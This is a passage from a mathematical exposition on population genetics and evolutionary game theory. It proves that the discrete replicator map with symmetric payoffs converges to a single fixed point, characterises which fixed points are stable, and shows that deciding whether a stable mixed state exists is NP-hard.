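in which strategies 1 and 2 are duplicates. Let $u = x_1 + x_2$. Both duplicates earn $2 - u$ and strategy 3 earns $1 + u$, so with strategy 3 and at least one duplicate present, payoffs are equal exactly when $u = 1/2$. The states $(s,\ 1/2 - s,\ 1/2)$ with $0 \leq s \leq 1/2$ are therefore all fixed, and each has mean fitness 1.5.

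The two strategies always have the same payoff, so $x_1/x_2$ never changes, by the ratio rule. From $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$ the population moves to about $(0.545,\ 0.182,\ 0.273)$, then to $(0.497,\ 0.166,\ 0.337)$, and the first share remains three times the second. Since $u$ tends to $1/2$, the limit is $(3/8,\ 1/8,\ 1/2)$, and each different starting ratio gives a different limit on the segment.

A continuum of fixed points can also arise without duplicates. Place four strategies on a ring, and let both parties to an encounter earn 1 plus the number of steps between their strategies:

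$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The imbalances between opposite strategies are $d_1 = x_1 - x_3$ and $d_2 = x_2 - x_4$. The payoffs are $2 - d_1$, $2 - d_2$, $2 + d_1$ and $2 + d_2$, and the mean fitness is $2 - d_1^2 - d_2^2$. Every state with $d_1 = d_2 = 0$ is fixed. These states form a segment, and the combined share $r = x_1 + x_3$ gives the position along it.

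In continuous time there is again a conserved quantity, $x_1x_3/(x_2x_4)$, because strategies 1 and 3 together always earn as much as strategies 2 and 4 together. The discrete map does not conserve it. Each generation multiplies it by $(4 - d_1^2)/(4 - d_2^2)$, and $r$ changes by

$$r' - r = \frac{r\,d_2^2 - (1 - r)\,d_1^2}{m} .$$

From $(0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0.2)$, where $r = 0.5$, the next values of $r$ are 0.479, 0.465 and 0.457, and the limit is about 0.443. Under the differential equation, $r$ converges to 0.449 from the same start. So the discrete population slides along the line of fixed points while it approaches the line, and its final position depends on every step it took. In this example the slide ends because $d_1$ and $d_2$ shrink by a roughly constant factor per generation, but a proof for every symmetric matrix cannot rely on such regular shrinking.

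### The convergence theorem

**Theorem.** Let $A$ be symmetric with non-negative entries, and let $m(x(0)) > 0$. Then the orbit of $x(0)$ converges to a single fixed point.

Losert and Akin proved in 1983 that every population converges to a single point, in both discrete and continuous time, and computer scientists usually cite their paper. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* calls theirs the first proof of pointwise convergence for a class of evolutionary dynamics. But Lyubich, Maistrovskii and Ol'khovskii, a group in Kharkov, had announced the result in 1976 in the three-page *Convergence to equilibrium under the action of selection in a single locus population*, and they published the complete proof in 1980 in *Selection-Induced Convergence to Equilibrium in a Single-Locus Autosomal Population*. Hofbauer credits both groups and B. Aulbach. Bürger includes the theorem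 among the basic facts about selection on one gene and stresses that it holds even where whole manifolds of equilibria exist.

According to *The Complexity of Genetic Diversity* by Mehta and colleagues, Losert and Akin used mean fitness as a potential function, a quantity that moves in only one direction along every orbit. Mean fitness is constant along a continuum of fixed points, so proving convergence to a single point there also requires something that distinguishes those points. Panageas and Piliouras provide this in continuous time for congestion games, in which players share resources that get worse as more players use them. Near each equilibrium, they add a second, local function taken from information theory. Their result covers games with a continuum of equilibria, such as one in which n players (n ≥ 4) each choose one of n machines and want to avoid crowded ones.

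### A proof with relative entropy

The same combination works for the discrete replicator map, with one extra term to pay for the finite steps. Let $p$ be a state in the limit set and $S$ its support. The *relative entropy*

$$H(x) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{x_i}$$

measures how far $x$ is from $p$. It is zero at $p$ and positive everywhere else, and a small value of $H$ forces $x$ to be close to $p$. The aim is to show that $H$, after a small correction, cannot increase while the population is near $p$. The population comes arbitrarily close to $p$ at some time, and from then on it cannot get away.

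One generation changes $H$ by $-\sum_{i\in S} p_i \ln(w_i/m)$. Near $p$ the strategies in $S$ all earn almost exactly the mean, so $w_i/m$ is close to 1. For $u \geq 1/2$ the logarithm satisfies $-\ln u \leq (1 - u) + (1 - u)^2$, and so

$$H(x') - H(x) \;\leq\; \frac{m - \sum_i p_iw_i}{m} + \sum_i p_i\,\frac{(w_i - m)^2}{m^2} .$$

Near $p$ each share $x_i$ with $i$ in $S$ is at least $p_i/2$, so the last sum is at most $2V(x)/m^2$.

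The first fraction needs symmetry, which gives $\sum_i p_iw_i = \sum_j x_j(Ap)_j$. A strategy in $S$ earns $m^*$ at the fixed point $p$, and therefore

$$m - \sum_i p_iw_i = (m - m^*) + \sum_{j \notin S} x_j\big(m^* - (Ap)_j\big) .$$

The term $m - m^*$ is never positive, because mean fitness approaches its limit from below. Only strategies that are absent from $p$ and whose fitness at $p$ is below the mean can make the right-hand side positive. We write $D$ for the set of these strategies.

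Strategies in $D$ do badly near $p$, so their shares shrink. Close enough to $p$, a strategy $j$ in $D$ earns less than the mean by at least half of $m^* - (Ap)_j$, so its share falls by at least $x_j(m^* - (Ap)_j)/(2m)$ in one generation. Twice this fall cancels what the strategy contributes to the increase in $H$. The variance term cancels against the rise in mean fitness, which is at least $3V/(4M)$. Both cancellations are built into the function

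$$L(x) = H(x) + 2\sum_{j \in D} x_j + K\,\big(m^* - m(x)\big), \qquad K = \frac{8M}{3m_0^2},$$

which therefore never increases along the orbit while the population is near $p$.

At $p$ itself $L$ is zero, and along the orbit $L$ is at least as large as $H$. Take any small $\eta > 0$, small enough that all states with $H < \eta$ lie in the region where the estimates hold. The orbit comes close enough to $p$ at some time for $L$ to be below $\eta$. One generation later $L$ is no larger, so $H$ is still below $\eta$ and the population is still in the region. The same reasoning applies to every later generation. Since $\eta$ was arbitrary, the orbit converges to $p$. ∎

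The last term of $L$ corrects for the curvature of the logarithm over a step of finite length, so it is unnecessary in continuous time. The same curvature makes the ring population end at 0.443 rather than 0.449.

### The Łojasiewicz inequality

A different proof bounds the length of the whole path. It uses an inequality about slopes that Stanisław Łojasiewicz published in 1963. Let $f$ be an *analytic* function, one that agrees near every point with a convergent power series, as all polynomials do. Let $q$ be a critical point of $f$, where the gradient is zero. Then there are a constant $c > 0$ and an exponent $\theta$ with $1/2 \leq \theta < 1$ such that

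$$|\nabla f(y)| \;\geq\; c\,|f(y) - f(q)|^{\theta}$$

for all $y$ close enough to $q$. The slope can be small only where little height is left to gain or lose.

For example, the slope of $f(z) = z^4$ is $4|z|^3 = 4f^{3/4}$, so $\theta = 3/4$. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Lojasiewicz inequality* explains that no exponent below $1/2$ is possible, and that $1/2$ works when the matrix of second derivatives at $q$ is invertible. Functions that are smooth but not analytic can violate the inequality. The function $e^{-1/z^2}$, set to zero at $z = 0$, has slope $2f/|z|^3$, which becomes negligible compared with $f^\theta$ near zero for every $\theta < 1$. Functions of this kind can be used to build smooth landscapes in which a path of steepest ascent circles forever without settling.

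Mean fitness is a polynomial, but the inequality does not apply to it directly on the simplex. At a corner where a missing strategy would do better, mean fitness has a non-zero slope into the simplex, although the corner is a fixed point. Hofbauer notes that the continuous-time equation follows the gradient of mean fitness under a suitable measure of distance. However, that measure works only in the interior of the simplex, and many orbits end on the boundary.

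A change of variables removes the difficulty. Put $x_i = y_i^2$. The shares sum to 1, so $y$ lies on the sphere of radius 1, and mean fitness becomes

$$f(y) = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,y_i^2y_j^2 ,$$

a polynomial of degree four. Its partial derivative with respect to $y_i$ is $4y_iw_i$, by the chain rule and symmetry. Only the part of the gradient along the sphere matters. The part that points away from the centre is $4m\,y_i$, and subtracting it leaves

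$$g_i = 4y_i(w_i - m), \qquad |g|^2 = 16\sum_i x_i(w_i - m)^2 = 16\,V(x) .$$

So the gradient on the sphere is zero exactly where the payoff variance is zero, which is at the fixed points. The boundary is no longer a problem, because a missing strategy has $y_i = 0$, and a small change in $y_i$ changes the strategy's share only by the square of that amount.

For the ring this is easy to check. The shortfall of mean fitness from its maximum is $d_1^2 + d_2^2$, and the payoff variance works out as

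$$V = r\,d_1^2 + (1 - r)\,d_2^2 - (d_1^2 + d_2^2)^2 .$$

Near any interior point of the segment, $V$ is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the shortfall, so $|g| = 4\sqrt V$ is at least a constant times the square root of the shortfall. The inequality holds there with $\theta = 1/2$, even though the fixed points are not isolated.

### Bounding the length of the path

The argument needs two estimates, one for the length of a step and one for the gain in mean fitness. On the sphere the replicator map takes $y_i$ to $y_i\sqrt{w_i/m}$. Since $|\sqrt u - 1| \leq |u - 1|$ for every $u \geq 0$,

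$$|y' - y|^2 = \sum_i x_i\Big(\sqrt{w_i/m} - 1\Big)^2 \;\leq\; \frac{V(x)}{m^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |y' - y| \;\leq\; \frac{|g|}{4m_0} .$$

A step is at most a constant times the gradient. The gain is at least a constant times the square of the gradient, by the earlier lower bound:

$$f(y') - f(y) \;\geq\; \frac{3}{4M}\,V(x) = \frac{3}{64M}\,|g|^2 .$$

In the sickle-cell example at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, the gradient has length 0.7. The step on the sphere has length 0.114, below the upper bound of 0.226, and mean fitness rises by 0.068, above the lower bound of 0.023.

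Now let $q$ be a limit point of the orbit on the sphere, and let $\delta_t = m^* - m(x(t))$ be the height that remains to be gained in generation $t$. If $\delta_t$ is ever zero, mean fitness can rise no further and the population is already at a fixed point. Otherwise $\delta_t$ is positive and decreases to zero. Since $\delta^{1-\theta}$ is a concave function of $\delta$,

$$\delta_t^{1-\theta} - \delta_{t+1}^{1-\theta} \;\geq\; (1 - \theta)\,\delta_t^{-\theta}\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t+1}) .$$

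While the orbit is near $q$, the Łojasiewicz inequality gives $\delta_t^{-\theta} \geq c/|g|$. The factor $\delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$ is the gain in mean fitness, which is at least $3|g|^2/(64M)$. One power of $|g|$ cancels, and the other is at least $4m_0$ times the length of the step. Writing $y(t)$ for the point on the sphere in generation $t$, this gives

$$|y(t+1) - y(t)| \;\leq\; B\,\big(\delta_t^{1-\theta} - \delta_{t+1}^{1-\theta}\big), \qquad B = \frac{16M}{3(1-\theta)\,c\,m_0} .$$

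When we add these bounds over consecutive generations, everything on the right cancels except the first and last terms. The path from generation $s$ onwards therefore has length at most $B\,\delta_s^{1-\theta}$ for as long as it stays near $q$.

It does remain there. Let the inequality hold within a distance $\rho$ of $q$. Because $q$ is a limit point and $\delta_t$ tends to zero, there is a generation $s$ in which the orbit is within $\rho/2$ of $q$ and $B\,\delta_s^{1-\theta}$ is less than $\rho/2$. To leave the neighbourhood, the orbit would have to travel at least $\rho/2$, and its remaining path is too short for that. So the bound holds for all later generations, the total path is finite, and a path of finite length converges to a single point. That point is $q$, since the orbit returns to $q$ arbitrarily closely. Squaring the coordinates shows that the population converges to the state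 with shares $q_i^2$. ∎

The entropy proof is more elementary, since it needs only logarithms and the lower bound on the rise, but the path-length proof gives more information. Once the population stays near its limit, its remaining distance on the sphere is at most $B\,\delta_t^{1-\theta}$, so a small shortfall in mean fitness means the population is close to its final state. The exponent $\theta$ also controls the speed of convergence.

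Hofbauer states the convergence theorem in his slides and then asks, "Does this follow from Lojasiewicz technique?" The argument above shows that it does. The general part of that argument is standard in optimisation. *A provably convergent alternating minimization method for mean field inference* (2015), which follows earlier work by Attouch and co-authors, lists three conditions that make a bounded sequence converge: each step must improve the function sufficiently, the gradient must be small when the step is small, and the function must satisfy a Łojasiewicz inequality at its critical points. The replicator map meets all three on the sphere. *Unifying abstract inexact convergence theorems and block coordinate variable metric iPiano* (2016) proves that the path length is finite for a much wider class of algorithms.

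The Kharkov group may have known this route decades earlier. Ol'khovskii's *The application of an inequality of Lojasiewicz to the theory of relaxation processes* (1973) connected the inequality with iterations of this general kind three years before the announcement about selection, and Seneta's 1978 paper cites both works. This is suggestive, but it does not establish how the 1980 proof works.

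### The map has a smooth inverse

By Losert and Akin's second theorem, the replicator map is a *diffeomorphism* of the simplex if all entries of $A$ are positive, even when the payoffs are not symmetric. This means that the map is smooth, every state has exactly one predecessor, and the predecessor depends smoothly on the state.

For two strategies, a short calculation proves the essential part. Let $z = x_1/x_2$. The ratio rule gives

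$$z' = z\,\frac{a_{11}z + a_{12}}{a_{21}z + a_{22}}, \qquad \frac{dz'}{dz} = \frac{a_{11}a_{21}z^2 + 2a_{11}a_{22}z + a_{12}a_{22}}{(a_{21}z + a_{22})^2} > 0 .$$

The new ratio increases with the old one, so the map preserves order and two different populations can never have the same successor. So if strategy 1's share rises in the first generation, it rises in every later one, and likewise if it falls. A share that moves in only one direction and stays between 0 and 1 must converge. With two strategies and positive payoffs, every population therefore settles at a single point, whether or not the payoffs are symmetric. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and the hawk–dove game, where mean fitness can fall.

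If some entries are zero, the map may not be one-to-one, or its inverse may not be smooth. When both kinds of double copy are lethal, every mixed population moves to $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ in one generation, so the map is not one-to-one. With the identity matrix, the map is one-to-one, but near a corner it roughly squares the small shares. Its inverse therefore takes square roots, which are not smooth at zero.

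Sigmund explains that the theorem matters for the discrete model because it means the replicator map cannot fold the simplex over on itself. Folding is the best-known route to chaos in one dimension, as in the map $z \mapsto 4z(1 - z)$, which sends both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.64. The theorem also implies that, with positive payoffs, a population never reaches a fixed point in a finite number of generations unless it started there, because the only predecessor of a fixed point is the point itself. Mehta and colleagues use the smooth inverse to show that if a set of populations has zero volume, so does the set of all its predecessors.

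A diffeomorphism can still go round in circles, however. With three strategies there is room to do so, as Hofbauer shows for versions of rock–scissors–paper. One of them has the payoffs

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

All payoffs are positive, so every state has exactly one predecessor. But the map conserves the quantity $x_1x_2x_3/m(x)$. For example, it is 0.01351 at $(0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$ and also one generation later, at about $(0.486,\ 0.297,\ 0.216)$. Every population that starts with all three strategies, except the one at the centre of the triangle, moves around a closed curve forever and never approaches a fixed point. In the differential equation with the same payoffs, all these populations spiral in to the centre.

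The example also shows why the two theorems need separate conditions. In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta and colleagues restate them as one theorem about positive matrices, without requiring symmetry. As worded, its claim of convergence is false for this matrix. This does not affect their conclusions, because they apply the theorem to a symmetric matrix.

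## Telling which fixed points attract populations

The convergence theorem guarantees that each population converges to a fixed point but does not determine which one. The three-strategy example has six fixed points, and almost every population converges to one of two of them. A fixed point $p$ is *stable* if populations stay as close to it as we like, provided they start close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and populations that start close enough also converge to it. The results below are for a single population with symmetric payoffs.

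### The local-maximum test

**Theorem.** Let $A$ be symmetric with non-negative entries, and let $p$ be a fixed point with $m(p) > 0$. Then $p$ is stable if and only if it is a local maximum of mean fitness on the simplex, and asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict local maximum.

A local maximum has to be at least as high as every nearby state, including states with strategies that are absent from $p$. Mehta and colleagues take the theorem from Lyubich's book, but it also has a short proof using the results of the previous section.

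*Proof.* We first show that all fixed points close enough to $p$ have the same mean fitness as $p$. If $x$ and $y$ are fixed points with the same support, every strategy in that support has fitness $m(y)$ at $y$, so $\sum_i x_i(Ay)_i = m(y)$. Since $A$ is symmetric, this sum also equals $\sum_i y_i(Ax)_i = m(x)$. Mean fitness is therefore constant on the fixed points of each support. If those points come arbitrarily close to $p$, the constant is $m(p)$ by continuity. Otherwise, some neighbourhood of $p$ contains none of them. There are finitely many supports, so one neighbourhood of $p$ works for all of them.

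Suppose that $p$ is not a local maximum. Then there are states arbitrarily close to $p$ with mean fitness above $m(p)$. A population that starts at one of them converges to a fixed point with mean fitness above $m(p)$, and every such point lies outside the neighbourhood. So $p$ is not stable.

Suppose that $p$ is a local maximum of the mean fitness $m$. If a population starts at a state $x$ near $p$, its mean fitness can rise by at most $m(p) - m(x)$, and the Łojasiewicz argument bounds the length of its path by a constant times $(m(p) - m(x))^{1-\theta}$. This bound tends to zero as $x$ approaches $p$, so a population that starts close enough to $p$ stays within any given neighbourhood of $p$. Hence $p$ is stable.

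If the maximum is strict, $p$ is the only fixed point nearby, since any other would have the same mean fitness. Populations that stay nearby therefore converge to $p$. Conversely, if $p$ is asymptotically stable, any other state $x$ close to $p$ leads to $p$ and gains mean fitness on the way, so $m(x) < m(p)$. ∎

Mean fitness always has a maximum on the simplex, so at least one fixed point is stable. There may be no asymptotically stable fixed point, as when all payoffs are equal, so that every state is fixed and none attracts its neighbours.

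Game theorists often use a different criterion, the *evolutionarily stable state* (ESS). This is a state $p$ that does better than every nearby state $x$ when the population is at $x$, so that $\sum_i p_i(Ax)_i > m(x)$. According to *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016), Hofbauer and Sigmund showed in 1988 that under symmetric payoffs an ESS is the same thing as a strict local maximum. The reason is the identity

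$$\sum_i p_i(Ax)_i - m(x) = \tfrac14\Big(m(p) - m\big(p + 2(x - p)\big)\Big) .$$

The advantage of $p$ over $x$ is a quarter of the drop in mean fitness from $p$ to the point that lies in the same direction as $x$ but twice as far from $p$. So $p$ has an advantage over all other states near it exactly when mean fitness is higher at $p$ than at those states.

### Growth factors near a fixed point

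We can apply the test without comparing $p$ with all its neighbours by approximating the map near $p$ with a linear one. The *eigenvalues* of the linear map are the factors by which it multiplies small deviations in certain directions each generation. The fixed point $p$ is asymptotically stable if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and unstable if any is above 1 in absolute value.

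Let $x = p + v$, where the entries of $v$ are small and sum to zero, and keep only terms proportional to $v$. A strategy that is absent from $p$ has the share $v_i$ and earns about $(Ap)_i$, so the map multiplies its share by

$$\frac{(Ap)_i}{m(p)} .$$

This gives one eigenvalue for each unused strategy.

For the remaining eigenvalues, let $v$ change only the shares of strategies in the support. Strategy $i$ then earns $m(p) + (Av)_i$. Mean fitness does not change to first order, because its change is $2\sum_i v_i(Ap)_i = 2m(p)\sum_i v_i = 0$. The deviation in the next generation is therefore

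$$v_i' = v_i + \frac{p_i\,(Av)_i}{m(p)} .$$

If $p$ uses $k$ strategies, this linear map has $k - 1$ eigenvalues on deviations that sum to zero. Each of the $n - k$ unused strategies contributes one more, for a total of $n - 1$, one for each dimension of the simplex. Introducing an unused strategy also changes the shares of the strategies already present, but this does not change the eigenvalues, because deviations within the support do not introduce unused strategies.

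The sign of the curvature of mean fitness determines which side of 1 these eigenvalues are on. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $1 + \mu$, then $p_i(Av)_i = \mu\,m(p)\,v_i$. Multiplying by $v_i/p_i$ and adding over the support gives

$$m(p + v) - m(p) = \sum_i v_i(Av)_i = \mu\,m(p)\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{p_i} .$$

So deviations along $v$ shrink if mean fitness curves downwards in that direction and grow if it curves upwards.

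The numbers $\mu$ are eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $p_ia_{ij}/m(p)$. These entries are non-negative and each column sums to 1, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. Mehta and colleagues also note that this matrix has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $\sqrt{p_ip_j}\,a_{ij}/m(p)$, so the eigenvalues are real. The factors $1 + \mu$ therefore lie between 0 and 2, and small deviations do not alternate in sign from one generation to the next.

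At the mixed fixed point $(8/9,\ 1/9)$ of the sickle-cell example, the only factor is $1 - (8/9)(0.1)/0.911 \approx 0.902$, which is below 1, so the point attracts. At the corner with only ordinary alleles, the missing sickle allele has the factor $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. At the other corner, the missing ordinary allele has the factor $1/0.2 = 5$. Both factors exceed 1, so neither allele can eliminate the other.

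### Two possible outcomes for three strategies

For the matrix with rows $(1, 3, 2)$, $(3, 2, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 3)$, the formulas give the following factors.

| Fixed point | Mean fitness | Factors for unused strategies | Factors within the support | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $1$ | $3,\ 2$ | none | Repels |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | $2$ | $3/2,\ 1/2$ | none | Saddle |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | $3$ | $2/3,\ 1/3$ | none | Attracts |
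| $(1/3, 2/3, 0)$ | $7/3$ | $4/7$ | $5/7$ | Attracts |
| $(0, 2/3, 1/3)$ | $5/3$ | $8/5$ | $7/5$ | Repels |
| $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ | $2$ | none | $1.289,\ 0.711$ | Saddle |

For the mixture of strategies 1 and 2, for example, take $v = (1, -1, 0)$. Then $(Av)_1 = 1 - 3 = -2$, and the factor is $1 + \tfrac13(-2)/\tfrac73 = 5/7$. At the centre, $p_i/m(p) = 1/6$ for every strategy, so a deviation $v$ becomes $v + Av/6$. On deviations whose entries sum to zero, $A$ has eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt3$, so the factors are $1 \pm \sqrt3/6$.

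The centre is a Nash equilibrium with all strategies present, but populations next to it usually move away. Suppose one population starts at $(0.34,\ 0.34,\ 0.32)$ and another at $(0.33,\ 0.33,\ 0.34)$. Strategy 3 earns more than strategy 1 when $x_2 < 1/3$, and more than strategy 2 when $x_3 > 1/3$, so it has the lowest payoff in the first population and the highest in the second. The first population loses strategy 3 and converges to $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$, while strategy 3 takes over the second.

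Mean fitness rises from 2.0004 to $7/3$ in one population and from 2.0001 to 3 in the other, so the population that starts with the higher mean ends with the lower one. Only the second population reaches 3, the highest value that the payoffs allow. The first ends at $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$, a strict local maximum of mean fitness, and cannot get from there to 3 by small changes without first losing mean fitness.

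The states that lead to the centre form a curve that separates the two groups of starting populations. The curve's two ends approach the corner where everyone uses strategy 1 and the point $(0,\ 2/3,\ 1/3)$, which are the two repelling points in the table.

Larger matrices can have many attracting points, but the support of one cannot contain the support of another. Suppose that $q$ is a local maximum and that its support contains the support of another state $p$. Along the line from $q$ to $p$, mean fitness starts with zero slope and cannot curve upwards. It therefore either falls all the way to $p$, so that it rises from $p$ towards $q$, or stays constant. In both cases $p$ is not a strict local maximum, so it is not attracting.

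Sperner's theorem bounds the size of such a family of sets. For 20 strategies, the bound is 184,756, less than a fifth of all possible supports. *On Tractable Convex Relaxations of Standard Quadratic Optimization Problems under Sparsity Constraints* (2023) cites this bound and reports that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with $n$.

### Why populations miss unstable points

A fixed point is *linearly unstable* if at least one of its factors exceeds 1. In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta and colleagues compare such a point to a coin standing on its edge, an equilibrium that almost no toss reaches.

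**Theorem.** If all payoffs are positive and symmetric, the starting states from which the population converges to a linearly unstable fixed point have total volume zero.

For three strategies, "volume" means area, and the curve through the centre has zero area. The edges of the triangle also have zero area, and some states on them lead to unstable points too. For instance, if strategy 1 is absent and $x_2 > 2/3$, the population converges to the corner with only strategy 2.

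The proof has four steps. First, by the centre-stable manifold theorem, all states whose entire future stays near a linearly unstable point $p$ lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the simplex. If a population starts near $p$ but off this surface, its deviation grows until it leaves the neighbourhood.

Second, a population that converges to $p$ eventually stays near $p$, and from then on it is on the surface. Its starting state therefore reaches the surface after some number $t$ of generations. Third, the replicator map has a smooth inverse when all payoffs are positive, so for each $t$ the set of states that reach the surface after $t$ generations has zero volume. There are countably many values of $t$, so the union of these sets also has zero volume.

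The last step deals with matrices that have a continuum of unstable fixed points, where taking one surface for each point could give too many surfaces. By Lindelöf's lemma, countably many of the neighbourhoods cover all the points, so the surfaces for those neighbourhoods are enough. This step relies on pointwise convergence to ensure that the population eventually stays in one neighbourhood.

The smooth inverse is also essential, because a map that is not one-to-one could send a region of positive volume into the surface. Baum and Eagon's maps for polynomials of higher degree do not always have an inverse. *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm* (Panageas, Piliouras and Wang, 2018) gives the example $P = x_1 + x_1^7x_2 + x_2^7$. For this polynomial, the ratio of the new $x_1$ to the new $x_2$ falls from about 33 at $x_1 = 0.7$ to 26 at $x_1 = 0.8$,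 then grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches 1, so some ratios must arise from more than one state.

### When a factor is exactly 1

The factors determine whether a fixed point attracts populations unless the largest factor is exactly 1. Mehta, Panageas and colleagues (2016) compare several kinds of stability to organise these cases in *The Computational Complexity of Genetic Diversity*, the published version of their 2014 paper. They write $\mathcal L$ for the set of fixed points to which a positive volume of starting states converges. A fixed point is *linearly stable* if no factor exceeds 1.

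They also define two notions that refer only to payoffs. A state $p$ is *Nash stable* if it is a Nash equilibrium and $\sum_i v_i(Av)_i \leq 0$ for every deviation $v$ within its support that sums to zero. It is *strict Nash stable* if every unused strategy would earn strictly less than the mean and the inequality is strict for every non-zero $v$. The eigenvalue formulas translate these conditions directly. Nash stable means that all factors are at most 1, and strict Nash stable means that all are below 1. The result is the chain

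$$\text{strict Nash stable} \subseteq \text{asymptotically stable} \subseteq \mathcal L \subseteq \text{linearly stable} = \text{Nash stable} .$$

Stable points also lie between the asymptotically stable and the linearly stable ones, but their place in the chain relative to $\mathcal L$ is not fixed. Mehta and colleagues show that the notions differ using simple maps of a line, such as $z \mapsto z - z^2/2$, for which 0 attracts nearby points on its right and repels those on its left. Replicator maps with symmetric payoffs can also behave in all of these ways.

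*Asymptotically stable but not strict Nash stable.* Take an allele that is harmful only in double copy, with payoffs

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

At the corner where the harmful allele is absent, the allele's factor is 1. Mean fitness is $1 - x_2^2/2$, which has a strict local maximum at this corner, so the allele disappears, though more and more slowly.

A fixed point can be linearly stable but unstable. Changing 0.5 to 2 makes the double copy beneficial. The factor is still 1 and the corner is still a Nash equilibrium, but mean fitness is now $1 + x_2^2$, which is lowest at the corner, and any population with even a trace of the new allele moves away from it.

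A state can be stable without attracting others. When all payoffs are equal, every state is stable, but each is the limit only of itself, so none belongs to $\mathcal L$ if there are at least two strategies.

*Attracting many populations while unstable.* This requires at least three strategies. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

for which strategy 1 always earns 3, strategy 2 earns $3 + x_2 - 2x_3$ and strategy 3 earns $3 - 2x_2 - x_3$. If $x_3 > 3x_2$, strategies 2 and 3 both earn less than 3, and strategy 2 earns less than strategy 3. The inequality $x_3 > 3x_2$ therefore continues to hold, and the population converges to strategy 1 alone. These starting states fill a quarter of the triangle. But if only strategies 1 and 2 are present, strategy 2 earns more than 3 and takes over, however rare it is at first. The corner belongs to $\mathcal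 L$, but it is not stable.

Such cases disappear under almost any small change in the payoffs, so for a generic matrix all the notions agree. For the exceptional matrices, however, even testing one given point can be hard. Suppose that $a_{1j} = a_{11}$ for every $j$, as in the last example. Then

$$m(x) = a_{11} + \sum_{i,j \geq 2} (a_{ij} - a_{11})\,x_ix_j ,$$

and the corner with only strategy 1 is stable exactly when the sum is never positive for non-negative $x_2, \dots, x_n$. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, recount Murty and Kabadi's proof that this kind of question is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast general method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

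### Predicting whether diversity can last

Geneticists want to know whether more than one allele can persist. With two alleles, both survive if individuals with one copy of each are fitter than individuals with two copies of either, a result Mehta and colleagues trace to H. Kalmus's 1945 work on fruit flies. With many alleles, the question becomes whether $\mathcal L$ contains a mixed state, one with at least two strategies in use. Mehta and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard to decide.

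Their proof translates a known hard problem into a payoff matrix. A *clique* in a graph is a set of points all linked to one another, and it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph with $n$ points has a clique of size $k$. Ahmadi and Zhang cite a theorem of Motzkin and Straus that if the payoff is 1 between linked points and 0 otherwise, the highest mean fitness is $1 - 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the number of points in the largest clique. Finding the highest attainable mean fitness is therefore NP-hard.

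To turn this into a question about stable points, the new matrix has $2n$ strategies, a *point strategy* and a *partner strategy* for each point of the graph. Let $h$ be a large number and $\varepsilon$ a tiny positive one. The payoffs are as follows:

- two different point strategies earn 1 from each other if their points are linked and $-h$ if not, and a point strategy earns 0 from itself;
- a point strategy and its own partner earn $k - 1$ from each other;
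- a partner strategy earns $h$ from itself;
- all other pairs earn $-\varepsilon$.

Suppose first that the graph has a clique of size $k$. Enlarge it until no further point is linked to all its members, and let $q \geq k$ be the final size. If the $q$ corresponding strategies have equal shares, each earns $(q-1)/q$. Any other point strategy would earn far less, because it meets at least one strategy from which it gets $-h$. The partner of a clique member would earn slightly less than $(k-1)/q$, which is also too little, and the other partners would earn $-\varepsilon$. For deviations $v$ within the clique,

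$$\sum_i v_i(Av)_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i v_i^2 = -\sum_i v_i^2 < 0 .$$

The state is therefore strict Nash stable, which makes it stable in every other sense too.

Conversely, suppose that some mixed state is Nash stable. Mean fitness must not curve upwards when a small share moves from one strategy in use to another, so $a_{ii} + a_{jj} \leq 2a_{ij}$ for every pair in the support. No partner strategy can satisfy this, because $h$ is too large. Two unlinked points cannot both be present, because that would require $0 \leq -2h$, which is false. The support is therefore a clique, and its $q$ members have equal payoffs, so each has a share of $1/q$. If $q$ were less than $k$, the partner of any member would have a payoff of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, which is more than the members' $1 - 1/q$. So $q \geq k$, and the graph has a clique of the required size.

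So for this matrix, a mixed stable state exists in any of the five senses, or in $\mathcal L$, exactly when the clique exists. Adding a constant to all payoffs makes them positive without changing which states are Nash stable or strict Nash stable, so the difficulty does not come from negative fitnesses. Mehta and colleagues show that deciding whether a particular allele can survive is equally hard.

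Finding some Nash equilibrium is also easy when both players receive the same payoff, because they can choose the pair of strategies with the largest entry in the matrix. That usually requires them to play different strategies, whereas a single population supplies both players from the same mixture. Even so, *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* shows that gradient descent finds an approximate symmetric equilibrium in polynomial time if the permitted error is not exponentially small. Such a search may well end at a state with only one strategy, which does not reveal whether a mixed stable state exists elsewhere.

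### Random fitnesses

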